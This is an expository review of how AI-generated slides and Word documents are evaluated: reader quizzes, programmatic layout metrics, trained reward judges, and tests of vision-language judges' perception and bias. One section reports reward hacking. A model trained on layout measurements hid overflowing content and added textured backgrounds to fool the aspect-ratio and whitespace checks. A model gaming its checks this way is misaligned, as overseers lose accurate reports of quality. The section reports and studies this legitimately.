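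The published SlideQA score for SlideGen is 83.9, but its scores on the two halves of the quiz, 73.56 and 92.25, average 82.9.

### What a quiz can miss

The HTML slides came second on the quiz but last on design. A model can extract facts from a page that people would find unpleasant to read. Liang and colleagues also take the text of HTML slides directly from the code, so tiny or badly placed text may not have lowered the slides' quiz scores.

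Another of their experiments shows more directly how little layout can affect these readers' quiz scores. Liang and colleagues replaced SlideGen's Arranger, the component that chooses a layout for each slide, with a simple rule. The average quiz score fell by only 1.8 points, while the judge's overall rating fell from 4.32 to 3.52 out of 5. Replacing the component that plans the content lowered the quiz score by 12.5 points, so the quiz was much better at detecting poor choices of content than poor layout.

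A quiz score also includes answers that readers could have guessed. GPT-4o's image posters in *Paper2Poster* had such garbled text that the judge gave them an average of 1.05 out of 5 for clarity. Readers still answered 60.4% of the interpretive questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for the authors' posters. Random guessing among four options would score 25%. The readers may have worked out many answers from the title, the topic or the wording of the options. Giving them the same questions without a poster would show how much of the score came from the poster.

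On the verbatim questions, the choice of readers mattered a great deal:

| Posters | Open readers | Closed readers |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the paper's authors | 51.8% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o images | 49.0% | 30.9% |
| PPTAgent | 39.6% | 12.0% |

PPTAgent's posters often had meaningless template text or large blank areas. The closed readers scored below chance on them, which suggests that they often replied "NA", as the prompt required. The open readers probably guessed more. They also scored almost the same on the authors' posters as on the garbled images, so averaging all six readers makes the quiz less sensitive to a bad poster.

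Human checks of both quizzes were small. One PhD student answered PaperQuiz questions about posters for five papers, and five PhD students answered SlideQA questions about slide decks for five papers. People and models ranked the methods similarly, but five papers per quiz are too few to show that the scores predict what an audience would learn. A model can also search the whole poster for each of 100 answers, while a conference visitor may have only a few minutes.

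Finally, a quiz can miss a false statement if no question covers it. If the recycling deck warns of a fine that doesn't exist, readers could still answer every question about the real rules correctly. PresentBench's fidelity items are better suited to catching this, because the judge compares everything on each slide with the source. A quiz may also need gates, because a wrong collection day may affect only one question in 100.

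## The case for measurement by program and for specially trained judges

Overall scores and checklists both depend on a general-purpose model detecting a page's faults. Some researchers argue that these models are unfit to grade layout and should be replaced where possible. A program can measure some faults directly, such as text that runs off the slide. For qualities that are harder to define, researchers can train a model on thousands of pairs of documents until it scores documents much as people would.

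*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) makes the fullest argument for measurement by program. The researchers trained a model to lay out slides better, which required scoring each of about 46,000 generated slides. Most of them work at Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, which makes slide-generating models, so they had a commercial interest in the result. They have released their code, data and model for others to check.

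### How a program measures layout

AeSlides grades slides written in HTML. A program opens each slide in a browser to get an image of the slide and the position of every element. It then measures four defects: distorted aspect ratio, excessive whitespace, colliding elements and visual imbalance.

A standard slide is 1280 by 720 pixels, a ratio of 16:9 or about 1.78. An HTML page grows taller if the model puts too much on it. The program loads the page in a window only 10 pixels high, measures the content's full height, and divides the width by that height. A page 900 pixels tall has a ratio of 1.42.

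To find whitespace, the program converts the picture to shades of grey. Around each point it takes a rectangle Ω, 151 pixels wide and 201 high, and calculates how much the brightness varies inside it:

σ(*x*, *y*) = √[(1/|Ω|) Σ (*I* − μ)²]  and  *F*(*x*, *y*) = min(σ(*x*, *y*), 50)/50,

where *I* is the brightness of each pixel in the rectangle, μ is their average and |Ω| is the number of pixels. A point counts as empty if *F* is below 0.05. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, that means a standard deviation below 2.5. The rectangle is large enough to span the gaps between lines of text, so ordinary spacing doesn't count as whitespace. The program ignores the edges of the slide and compares the empty area with the area that has content.

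The program detects collisions from the positions of the elements. It checks for boxes that overlap, extend outside the box that contains them, or cross the edge of the slide. It makes exceptions for elements such as watermarks and corner badges, unless they cover the main content.

For imbalance, it finds the visual centre of all the elements, (*x*, *y*), and measures how far this is from the centre of the slide, (*x*₀, *y*₀):

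*d* = √[((*x* − *x*₀)/0.05)² + ((*y* − *y*₀)/0.15)²].

Both coordinates run from 0 to 1. *d* is 2 if the visual centre is a tenth of the slide's width too far right, but only 0.67 if it is a tenth of the height too low, because people notice sideways imbalance more.

### Comparing the program with GPT-5.2

Six annotators experienced in slide design labelled 2,068 slides for 21 kinds of defect. Pan and colleagues used these labels to test the program and several general models. Each model received a picture of the slide and a description of the four defects, including the 16:9 standard, and scored the slide from 0 to 5 for each defect.

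The table gives two measures, F1 and AUC. F1 combines the share of flagged slides that have the defect with the share of defective slides that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the chance that a random slide with the defect gets a worse score than a random slide without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Defect | Coin flip, F1 | GPT-5.2, F1 | Program, F1 | GPT-5.2, AUC | Program, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
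| Distorted aspect ratio | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Excessive whitespace | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Element collision | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Visual imbalance | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.2 did worse than a coin flip on aspect ratio because it accepted nearly every slide, including some that were almost square. The coin flip reached an F1 of 0.58 because the defect is so common. That score implies that roughly 70% of the test slides had a distorted ratio, so flagging every slide would score about 0.82. The program's 0.83 is barely higher, and the AUC figures are better evidence that it outperforms GPT-5.2. Since the program measures the ratio directly, its remaining disagreements with the annotators probably come from how much distortion they considered acceptable.

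The program's F1 for collisions was only slightly higher than GPT-5.2's. Pan and colleagues blame borderline cases in the labels. Their results strongly support measuring aspect ratio by program, but provide much weaker support for measuring collisions that way.

They also had the models reason before answering, answer yes or no, or weight possible scores by their probabilities. None of these changes made detection more accurate, though newer models may do better.

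The program is also cheaper. Checking 50,000 slides with GPT-5.2 would cost about $200, while Pan and colleagues put the program's cost at about zero. That estimate seems to leave out the 20 servers they used for rendering and measuring.

### GPT-5.2's overall scores

GPT-5.2 and human annotators also rated the overall layout of the same slides. Between the two sets of ratings, the quadratic weighted kappa was about 0.19 and the Spearman correlation about 0.22, both very low. GPT-5.2 gave higher scores than people did, but that alone can't explain the low Spearman correlation. The annotators agreed with each other much better, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.7.

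Aspect ratio may explain much of the disagreement. The annotators said it affected their overall ratings more than anything else, and it was the defect GPT-5.2 was worst at detecting.

The average scores show how this affected comparisons between systems. GLM-4.7-Flash is the Zhipu model that Pan and colleagues started from.

| Slides made by | GPT-5.2's score | GPT-5-mini's score | People's score |
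|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.154 | 4.454 | 3.076 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.121 | 4.538 | 3.442 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.988 | 4.654 | 3.314 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash with DeepPresenter | 3.875 | 4.396 | 3.107 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash trained on GPT-5-mini's scores | 4.033 | 4.754 | 3.354 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash trained on the program's scores (AeSlides) | 4.058 | 4.771 | 3.561 |

GPT-5.2 scored its own slides highest, while people scored them lowest. Pan and colleagues see this as self-preference, but GPT-5.2 scored its own slides only 0.033 points above Claude's. Another possible cause is that GPT-5.2 misses distorted ratios, which would make it overrate such slides whoever made them. Only 26% of its own slides were within 5% of the standard ratio. GPT-5-mini, from the same developer, scored GPT-5.2's slides below Claude's and below those of the untrained Zhipu model.

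GPT-5.2's averages were more useful for comparing versions of one model. It put the four GLM versions in the same order as people did, although its scores were closer together. Averaging over many slides can reveal a difference that is too small to show up reliably on single slides, but it doesn't help judge whether a particular slide is good.

A system that relies on a judge to fix its own slides can fail when the judge is too lenient. DeepPresenter renders each slide, asks a VLM to look for problems and revises the slide for up to ten rounds. When Pan and colleagues used it with GLM-4.7-Flash and a small Zhipu VLM, the VLM approved the slide after one round in about 70% of cases, often despite obvious faults. People scored the resulting slides lower than the ones GLM-4.7-Flash made on its own.

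### When a judge's score becomes the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training makes the attempts with high scores, or *rewards*, more likely. Pan and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash make eight versions of each slide. The training method compares each version with the others:

*A* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*,

where *r* is the version's reward, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training encourages versions with a positive *A* and discourages those with a negative one. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

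About 30% of the groups had eight identical scores when the reward was GPT-5-mini's rating of a picture of the slide, compared with 0.14% when the reward came from the program's measurements.

Training on GPT-5-mini's ratings raised the human score only slightly, from 3.314 to 3.354. The share of slides within 5% of the standard ratio rose from 36% to 45%. It reached 64% when GPT-5-mini rated the HTML code instead of the picture, perhaps because a model can find the page size in the code. But collisions became more common and the human score didn't improve. With GPT-5-nano, an even smaller judge, whitespace got worse whether the judge rated pictures or code.

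Pan and colleagues also found signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. GPT-5-mini scored slides from the model trained on its own ratings above those from an early AeSlides version (4.754 against 4.729), while people and GPT-5.2 preferred the AeSlides ones. The evidence that the model learned to exploit GPT-5-mini is weak, though, because the difference is tiny and GPT-5-mini scored the final AeSlides version above both. A clearer problem is that training on those ratings improved the model little.

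The program gave more detailed feedback. For aspect ratio, the reward is

*R* = exp(−16*u*² − 64 max(−*u* − 0.04, 0)²),

where *u* is the natural logarithm of the slide's ratio divided by 16/9. A perfect slide gets 1. A slide that is 648 pixels high instead of 720 gets 0.84, and one that is 800 high gets 0.64, because the second term adds a penalty for overlong slides. Even a small improvement changes the reward.

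After one training pass over about 5,700 prompts, 85% of the model's slides were within 5% of the standard ratio. Whitespace fell by 44%, collisions by 43% and imbalance by 28%. The human ratings are stronger evidence, since the model was trained on these same measures. Ratings from annotators who didn't know which system had made each slide rose from 3.314 to 3.561. The lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was small, and it was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

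### How the model gamed the program

The model exploited weaknesses in the program too. To get the right aspect ratio, it used HTML settings that fix a page's minimum height or hide whatever doesn't fit. The page then measured 16:9 even if readers couldn't see all of its content. To reduce the measured whitespace, it added textured backgrounds, which gave empty areas visual variation.

Pan and colleagues fixed both measures. The program now removes those settings before it measures the page's height. Before it looks for whitespace, it removes background images and blurs the picture to smooth out texture. The researchers preferred these fixes to adding penalties, which had made the model stop producing riskier designs.

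Supporters of measurement by program argue that gaming a program is easier to diagnose than gaming a judge. A person can read the program, see why a textured background lowers the whitespace score, and change the rule, whereas nobody can read the rule a VLM uses to give a score of 4. But someone has to notice the trick before they can fix the program, and the next trick may be different.

Another experiment shows that slides can get worse while their program score rises, even without such tricks. AeSlides training normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training without it raised the share of slides with the right aspect ratio to 95%, improved the other three measures, and increased the total reward from 3.35 to 3.89 out of 4. But the model now used a few safe templates instead of its earlier variety of designs, and none of the four measures rewards variety.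 GPT-5-mini's average score fell only slightly, from 4.77 with normal training to 4.72, perhaps because it judged one slide at a time.

### A judge trained on pairs of documents

A specially trained judge can learn what good formatting looks like without anyone writing a rule for it. In *DOCREWARD*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one for Word documents such as forms, policies and course outlines.

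Liu and colleagues wanted a judge that would ignore the quality of the writing, so the two documents in each training pair have the same text. They took documents made by people, removed all the formatting, and had AI models lay out the text again. They discarded a new version if its length differed from the original's by more than 20 words or its text didn't match closely enough.

DocReward starts from Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM. It receives pictures of the pages and returns one number. For each training pair, the Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly the model's scores fit the label:

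*L* = ln(1 + e^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)),

where *R*₁ is the score of the version labelled better and *R*₂ is the score of the other one. Training adjusts the model to make *L* smaller. In one of the paper's examples, two layouts of the same form scored 5.34 and 2.11. If the label favours the first, the loss is only 0.04. If it favours the second, the loss is 3.27, which pushes the model to change its scores. Only the difference matters, so a score of 5.34 has no meaning on its own.

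In the revised version, Liu and colleagues tested DocReward on 1,443 pairs that people had ranked:

| Judge | Pairs on which it agreed with people |
|---|---|
| DocReward, 7 billion parameters | 82.3% |
| GPT-5, comparing the two documents | 68.9% |
| GPT-5, scoring each document separately | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL before this training, scoring separately | 46.0% |

DocReward also led on kinds of documents it wasn't trained on (77.5%, against 68.4% for GPT-5) and on documents in French, Spanish and Russian (77.9% against 60.4%).

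Giving the model the text and its position on the page, as well as the pictures, lowered agreement from 87.9% to 84.4% in a test on some of the pairs. The pictures seem to have been enough for judging format.

### What DocReward learned from its labels

The training data contain 117,108 pairs. In 36,664 of them, one document is the human-made original, which is always labeled as better. No one checked the pairs individually. This rule is reasonable if the originals are usually well formatted, but it is wrong whenever an AI model improves on a poorly formatted original. It could also become outdated as AI systems get better at formatting.

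All the AI versions were made with the same Python library for Word files, so these labels could also teach DocReward to recognise traces of that library instead of good design. The results in the paper's first version are consistent with this, but don't prove it. When one document in a pair was human-made, DocReward agreed with people on 97.4% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for GPT-5. When AI had made both, DocReward agreed on 78.2% and GPT-5 on 64.9%. The second comparison is more relevant to anyone choosing between generated documents, and DocReward still led by 13 points.

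GPT-5 labelled the other 80,444 pairs, in which AI had made both documents. It also filtered the originals, since Liu and colleagues kept only documents that GPT-5 scored above 8 out of 10. DocReward is therefore trained partly on the judgments of the general model it is supposed to replace. But GPT-5 could see the human-made original as a reference when labelling. With that reference, its choices matched people's 92.5% of the time in a check on 120 pairs, compared with 68.9% without a reference on a different set of pairs.

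The human rankings in the test may also favour originals. The annotators, three PhD students with different backgrounds, knew which document was human-made and used it as a reference, though their instructions warned that it might not be the best. Their average Cohen's kappa was high, at 0.83, but some of that agreement could come from all three favouring the original when unsure.

Position bias can't affect DocReward, because it scores each document alone. Among the general models in the first version of the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the first document in 189 of the 473 test pairs, GPT-4o in 202 and GPT-5 in 240. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o therefore leaned towards the second document, while GPT-5 was balanced overall. The appendix of the revised version has no analysis of position bias. Neither version's figures show how many individual verdicts would change if the documents swapped places.

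Liu and colleagues also tested whether DocReward could improve documents without changing the system that makes them. In this *best-of-N* test, GPT-5 laid out the same text eight times. DocReward and GPT-5 each picked one of the eight layouts, another pick was made at random, and a person ranked the three picks.

| Picked by | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocReward | 60.8% | 16.9% | 22.3% |
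| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 40.0% | 22.3% |
| Random choice | 24.6% | 66.2% | 9.2% |

Each row pools 130 comparisons against the other two methods, so 60.8% is DocReward's win rate against both combined, not against GPT-5 alone. The test is still useful because all the candidates were AI-generated, so DocReward couldn't succeed just by recognising a human-made document.

DocReward gives no reasons for its scores, so someone whose report scores 2.11 doesn't learn whether to change the headings or the margins.

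### Measuring colour, contrast and rhythm

AeSlides needs the slide's code for some of its measurements. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlidesGen-Bench*, measure design from pictures of the finished slides, so they can compare PowerPoint files, web pages and slides drawn by an image model. Their program scores four qualities:

- **Harmony:** how well the colours fit standard combinations, and how consistent they are across the deck.
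- **Engagement:** how colourful the slides are, and how much this varies.
- **Usability:** the contrast between text and its background.
- **Rhythm:** how visual complexity changes from one slide to the next.

For contrast, a separate model first finds the areas with text. The program then calculates

*c* = (*L*₁ + 0.05)/(*L*₂ + 0.05)  and  score = ln *c*/ln 21,

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours. Black on white has the maximum contrast of 21 and scores 1. Grey text with a contrast of 4.5 scores 0.49.

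The rhythm measure borrows a formula from the study of heartbeats:

√[(1/(*N* − 1)) Σ (*Sᵢ*₊₁ − *Sᵢ*)²],

where *Sᵢ* is the complexity score of slide *i* and *N* is the number of slides. It is zero if every slide is equally complex.

Yang and colleagues compared the combined score with people's rankings of decks from nine slide-making products and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.57 for a VLM's ratings, 0.52 for a VLM's pairwise choices and 0.53 for PPTEval. The human figure was 0.85. Rhythm alone reached 0.62 and text contrast 0.57, so one simple measurement did about as well as the VLM's ratings. Colour harmony (0.31) and engagement (0.22) did poorly on their own.

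The program had some advantage because Yang and colleagues adjusted its settings to fit human rankings of 50 pairs of slides, while the VLMs had no such tuning. The paper also gives conflicting values for some settings. The ideal amount of rhythm, for example, is 0.03 in one place and 0.02 in another. People will get the same results from the program only if they use the same settings, so anyone repeating the test should check the released code.

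Programs can also inspect features that a picture doesn't show. Users can't change the data in a chart made of loose rectangles, even though it may look the same as a real PowerPoint chart. Yang and colleagues grade how easy decks are to edit on a scale from 0 to 5, and a deck must pass each level to reach the next. The product with the highest score for looks, a mode of Skywork that draws slides as images, reached only level 1. Quark came last for looks but was the only product to reach level 3.

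A smaller study suggests that measurements can work even without human ratings to train on. *Seeing Like a Designer Without One* (Inui, Oh and Kuan, 2025) combines seven measures, including whitespace, text density and balance, with a numerical description of each slide from the image model CLIP. The program compares a slide with 12,000 lecture slides and gives it a worse score the more unusual it is.

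Inui and colleagues tested the method on six student talks with 115 slides, which six people had rated. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for OpenAI's o3, 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4. But with only six decks, the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation, also 0.83, runs from 0.05 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The result also comes from the best of several combinations they tried on the same decks, and they call their findings preliminary. The method would also mark down an original and effective design for being unlike ordinary lecture slides.

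### What programs can't measure

These layout measures don't assess whether a slide is true, relevant or persuasive. In the recycling example, a program could find the caption that runs off the bottom of deck B. It would find nothing wrong with deck A, which looks good but has no calendar. A calendar with the wrong collection days would get the same layout score as a correct one. Two slides could also be perfectly balanced even though the evidence on the first contradicts the conclusion on the second.

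Even some visual faults depend on meaning. Pan and colleagues' annotators labelled 21 kinds of defect. The most common was an unsuitable image, with a rate of 80.8%, but AeSlides doesn't measure whether images are suitable. A program can check an image's size and position, but it has no simple rule for deciding whether a photograph suits the topic. Whitespace is also only sometimes a fault. Pan and colleagues left out title pages and section dividers, partly because those pages follow different design principles.

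SlidesGen-Bench still tests content with a reader quiz, for which a VLM first extracts the text, figures and other information from each slide. The VLM can again misread slides at this step. Of 2,499 wrong answers, 6.6% occurred because it missed visible information, such as the word "fourth" on a crowded slide about the film industry.

A grader can therefore divide the work. For the recycling decks, a program would check the slide size, the contrast and whether anything crosses the edge. A judge with access to the city's rules would check that the calendar is there and its dates are right.

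## Can the judge see what is wrong?

Repeated runs and majority votes can't reveal a fault that the judge never detects, such as the caption that runs off slide 5 of deck B. Even a grader that checks layout with a program depends on the judge to detect other faults.

Models differ greatly in what they detect, so a test of GPT-4o is weak evidence about GPT-6. The broadest test on slides used models available by August 2025. Tests of models from 2026 are narrower or use other material, such as app screens.

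### Reading what is on a slide

In *VLM-SlideEval* (2025), Kang, Bao and Goswami, who work on PowerPoint at Microsoft, ran three tests on 100 public decks (1,948 slides). They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, and counted GPT-5 as two models because they ran it with both minimal and high reasoning.

In the first test, the model received an image of one slide and had to list every element with its position, size, text, font and colour. A program then paired the listed elements with the real ones in the PowerPoint file and rejected poor matches.

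| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements found (F1) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Text read correctly (F1) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Overlap of listed and real boxes | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Font identified correctly | 17% | 33% | 32% | 42% |

The overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Even for o3 and GPT-5, the centre of a matched element was off by an average of 4% of the slide's diagonal. On a slide of 960 by 540 pixels, that is 44 pixels, too coarse to show whether neighbouring boxes touch. But grading doesn't require coordinates, and a judge may detect that two boxes overlap even if it can't locate them exactly.

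Crowded slides were a problem mainly for the older models. GPT-4.1 returned a usable list for 95.5% of the simplest slides but only 18.2% of those with more than 32 elements. o3 and GPT-5 did so for over 99% of slides at every level of complexity.

### Scoring slides as they get worse

For the second test, Kang and colleagues chose 234 slides and had a program damage them in ten steps, from mild to severe. It damaged one aspect at a time:

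- **Geometry:** it moved and resized elements.
- **Text:** it added typing errors, removed text boxes and inserted irrelevant ones.
- **Style:** it changed fonts, sizes and colours.

The models scored a sample of these slides twice, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 100. Sensitivity is the Spearman correlation between the severity of the damage and the drop in score. A second measure is the share of steps up in severity at which the score didn't rise.

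| Damage | Orderly steps, 1–5 scale | Orderly steps, 1–100 scale | Sensitivity with the longer scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 87–95% | 62–73% | No clear gain |
| Style | 88–98% | 63–81% | No clear gain |
| Text | 100% | 88–92% | From 0.51 to 0.75 for GPT-5 with high reasoning |

The share of orderly steps favours the short scale, because a step counts as orderly even when the score stays the same. A judge that gave every slide a 3 would get 100%. Ties probably explain the perfect result for text on the short scale, where GPT-5's sensitivity was only about 0.5. The sensitivity figures are therefore a better guide to choosing a scale.

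A rubric probably shouldn't use the same scale for everything. For layout and style, a score of 73 or 76 out of 100 carries no more information than a 4 out of 5. For text, a five-point scale hides differences that the judge can detect, so a longer scale or a count of errors would work better. The prompt for the 100-point scale described only the lowest, middle and highest scores, and a rubric that defined more scores might give different results.

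The test also gives little evidence about small faults. Even at the mildest step, the sideways shifts had a standard deviation of 54 pixels on a slide 960 pixels wide. A title five pixels out of line would be much harder to notice.

The models agreed with each other far more about geometry and style than about text. At a given level of damage, the Spearman correlation between two models' scores was often above 0.8 for geometry and style. The lowest correlation for geometry was 0.78, between GPT-4o and o3. The highest for text was only about 0.55, even though both models were versions of GPT-5. Replacing the judge is therefore likely to change text scores more than geometry scores. High agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, since several models can miss the same fault.

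### Following the order of a deck

In the third test, the models had to put a shuffled deck back in order. Kang and colleagues measured the result with Kendall's tau, which is the number of slide pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect order scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.12, so they put 52% to 56% of pairs in the right order. Only o3 and GPT-5 with high reasoning usually returned a list of about the right length.

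Some slides could swap places without harming a deck, so a score of 1 isn't a realistic target. Without a human score on the same task, it's hard to tell how poor 0.12 is.

Noticing that a deck is out of order seems easier than repairing it. In *SlideLab*, Vats, Sharma and Wang (2026) damaged 15 good decks in four ways and used GPT-5.4 to grade them by four methods. Their own method, ConfArena, simulates a conference talk. Models acting as attendees follow the slides one at a time and ask questions, while a model acting as an examiner compares each slide with the research paper.

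| Damage | PresentBench | PPTEval | SlidesGen-Bench | ConfArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides shuffled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Figures shrunk by half | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slides removed | No | No suitable score | Yes | Yes |
| One false number | No | Yes | No | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the relevant score moved in the expected direction, not that the judge identified the fault. PPTEval's "yes" for the false number is doubtful, because its judge doesn't see the source paper and could recognise the error only if it contradicted something else in the deck. PresentBench's judge has the source, yet its score didn't respond to the error. Vats and colleagues designed both ConfArena and the damage, which gave their method an advantage.

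### Finding and naming design flaws

A useful critic has to identify what is wrong as well as lower the score. For *SlideAudit*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 600 slides from government decks, public Google Slides and an AI generator, then made three damaged versions of each, bringing the total to 2,400. Three trained annotators checked every slide, and a flaw counted if at least two marked it.

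They then tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 200 of the slides, with 19 types of flaw. When the prompt simply asked for problems, the models' F1 ranged from 0.476 to 0.531. When it named and defined the 19 flaws, the range rose to 0.587–0.655. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because another model had to translate the free-form answers into the 19 categories. But in a separate test, in which three people assessed GPT-4o's plans for fixing 50 slides, the definitions also reduced the share of incorrect or excessive criticisms from 34.6% to 9.6%.

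A longer prompt isn't always better. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.577 with seven general design principles, but only 0.331 with 70 sample criticisms. Adding computed information about contrast, grouping and visual attention to the 19 definitions lowered the scores slightly. A rubric should therefore define the faults that matter without giving the judge too many examples.

GPT-4o's F1 with the best prompt was 0.578 over all 2,400 slides. Averaged across the types of flaw, about 42% of the flaws it reported didn't match the labels, and it missed about 42% of the labelled flaws. The labels are uncertain because agreement between the annotators was low (Fleiss' kappa was 0.26), so some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable differences in taste.

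GPT-4o was also poor at locating flaws that it had identified correctly. Its boxes had an average overlap of 0.248 with the annotators' boxes. Two boxes of the same size have about that overlap when one is shifted sideways by 60% of its width.

### What newer models find

Recent models do much better on clear layout defects. In *ReDeck* (September 2026), GPT-5.4 checked slides one at a time for cut-off text, overlapping elements, cropped images and content running past the slide's edge. On 150 slides, it flagged 86% of those with a defect and 8% of the clean ones. Two people had labelled the slides beforehand and agreed with a kappa of 0.78, so these defects were also much easier to agree on than SlideAudit's flaws.

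This result is hard to compare with older ones because F1 depends on how common a defect is. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.80 for overlaps, and ReDeck's figures imply that about 40% of its slides had one. If only 10% had an overlap, the same judge's F1 would be about 0.55. The instructions also differ: Pan and colleagues told their models to flag only obvious problems and to ignore harmless overlaps such as subtle badges, while ReDeck's rubric counts any element even partly outside the slide. A higher score than in an earlier test may therefore come from different slides or a different prompt, not a better model.

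ReDeck's figures also imply that about 40% of the slides had each of the four defects and about 40% had at least one. Nearly every faulty slide would then have had all four, which is odd. The results for each defect therefore need more caution than the overall result.

*EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on slides that an AI system had edited, showing it each slide before and after the edit. The model flagged 69 of 88 slides with known defects, while two people who saw the same images flagged 50 and 66. Many of the defects that people missed involved small elements such as page numbers, footers and web addresses. The original annotators had found these defects with help from outlines and marks that showed what had changed.

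The result suggests that GPT-6 Luna can find defects about as well as a person who looks for less than a minute. But there is no figure for how often the model flags clean slides, and a judge that flagged everything would have found all 88 defects. One of the two people flagged only one of 30 clean slides, and the other flagged two.

*ScreenProof* (2026) tested some of the newest models in November and found that their main weakness was false alarms. It used screenshots of apps and web pages, so its results may not carry over exactly to slides.

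| Test | Judge | Faults found | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReDeck*, slides | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 8% |
| Kim and colleagues, edited slides | GPT-6 Luna | 78% | No figure |
| *ScreenProof*, screens | Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 18% |
| *ScreenProof*, screens | GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% | 36–38% |
| *ScreenProof*, screens | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 62–82% |

The ScreenProof rows give the detection rate for general faults, and the ranges cover real and generated pages. Some of the faults are subtle. On one page, an air-quality card was missing the background that the cards beside it had, and no judge noticed. Newer models thus seem fairly good at finding text that runs off a page, but much less reliable at finding inconsistencies that a designer would notice.

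Judges also have trouble with the appearance of charts. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) attributes 26.7% of GPT-5.2's errors in comparing charts to aesthetics, such as legibility and overall presentation.

Training can help a small model with a narrow task. Kim and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to decide whether an edit had introduced a serious visual defect, and its accuracy rose from about 60% to 93.2%. The test used artificially damaged slides like those in the training data, so the model may do worse on the defects that real editing systems produce.

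### Verdicts that barely depend on the image

Sometimes a judge receives the evidence but makes little use of it. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this on 1,804 samples with 26 models, the newest from late 2025. The main task was to score, from 1 to 10, an answer to a question about an image. Each judge scored a sample twice, before and after one change to the material.

They used nine kinds of change, one for each type of bias. Five remove or replace something essential, such as the image, and should lower the score. The other four, such as a slight change to the image or an added caption, should leave it alone. The two metrics are averages over the samples:

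bias-deviation = max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0)/(*y* − 1)

bias-conformity = 1 − |*y* − *ŷ*|/max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*),

where *y* is the first score and *ŷ* is the second. Suppose an answer gets 9 with the right image and 7 with a black rectangle. Its bias-deviation is 2/8, or 0.25, although a judge that relied on the image should be close to 1. If a harmless change lowers a score from 9 to 8, the bias-conformity is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

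The table gives the bias-deviation for three of the changes.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Nearly all the judges reacted when the question didn't fit the answer, but many reacted only weakly when the image didn't fit it, which Lee and colleagues call modality neglect. The degree of neglect varied widely even among strong models, so general ability is a poor guide to whether a judge uses the image.

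When the image is black, the sensible response may be to refuse to give a score, so Lee and colleagues let three of the judges answer "N/A". The judges did so for 7% to 26% of the samples, and the overall results changed little. Telling the judge to inspect the question, image and answer separately helped somewhat, raising Qwen3-VL 8B's average across the nine types from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645.

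Slide judges that receive extracted text along with the images, as in the SlidesWeaver study, could have the same problem. A grader can check for this by replacing the images with blank ones. If the design score barely falls, the judge is mostly grading the text.

Park and colleagues examined why judges accept answers that contradict an image. Sometimes the judge misread the image. In other cases it could read the image correctly but still followed the answer's description of it. For Flex-Judge, one of their two small open models, misreading caused errors in 9.4% of cases and following the answer caused errors in 14.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the figures were 14.0% and 16.4%.

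The judges did well at rejecting answers with both a visual error and faulty reasoning, but were less accurate when the visual error came with fluent, plausible reasoning. Park and colleagues then trained Flex-Judge to rank a correct answer, one with only a visual error and one with both kinds of error. This reduced its total error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. A confident caption describing a trend that a slide's chart doesn't show can mislead a judge in the same way.

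Newer models may have even less trouble with perception, at least in simple images. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), models including Gemini 3.8 Flash copied out the contents of diagrams almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 0.994. For 68% of their wrong answers to questions about the diagrams, they had copied the diagram exactly. A sharper image would fix few of the errors on such diagrams. Slides with photographs, small text and tight spacing are harder to read, so perception may matter more there.

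### Whether the judge applies the named criterion

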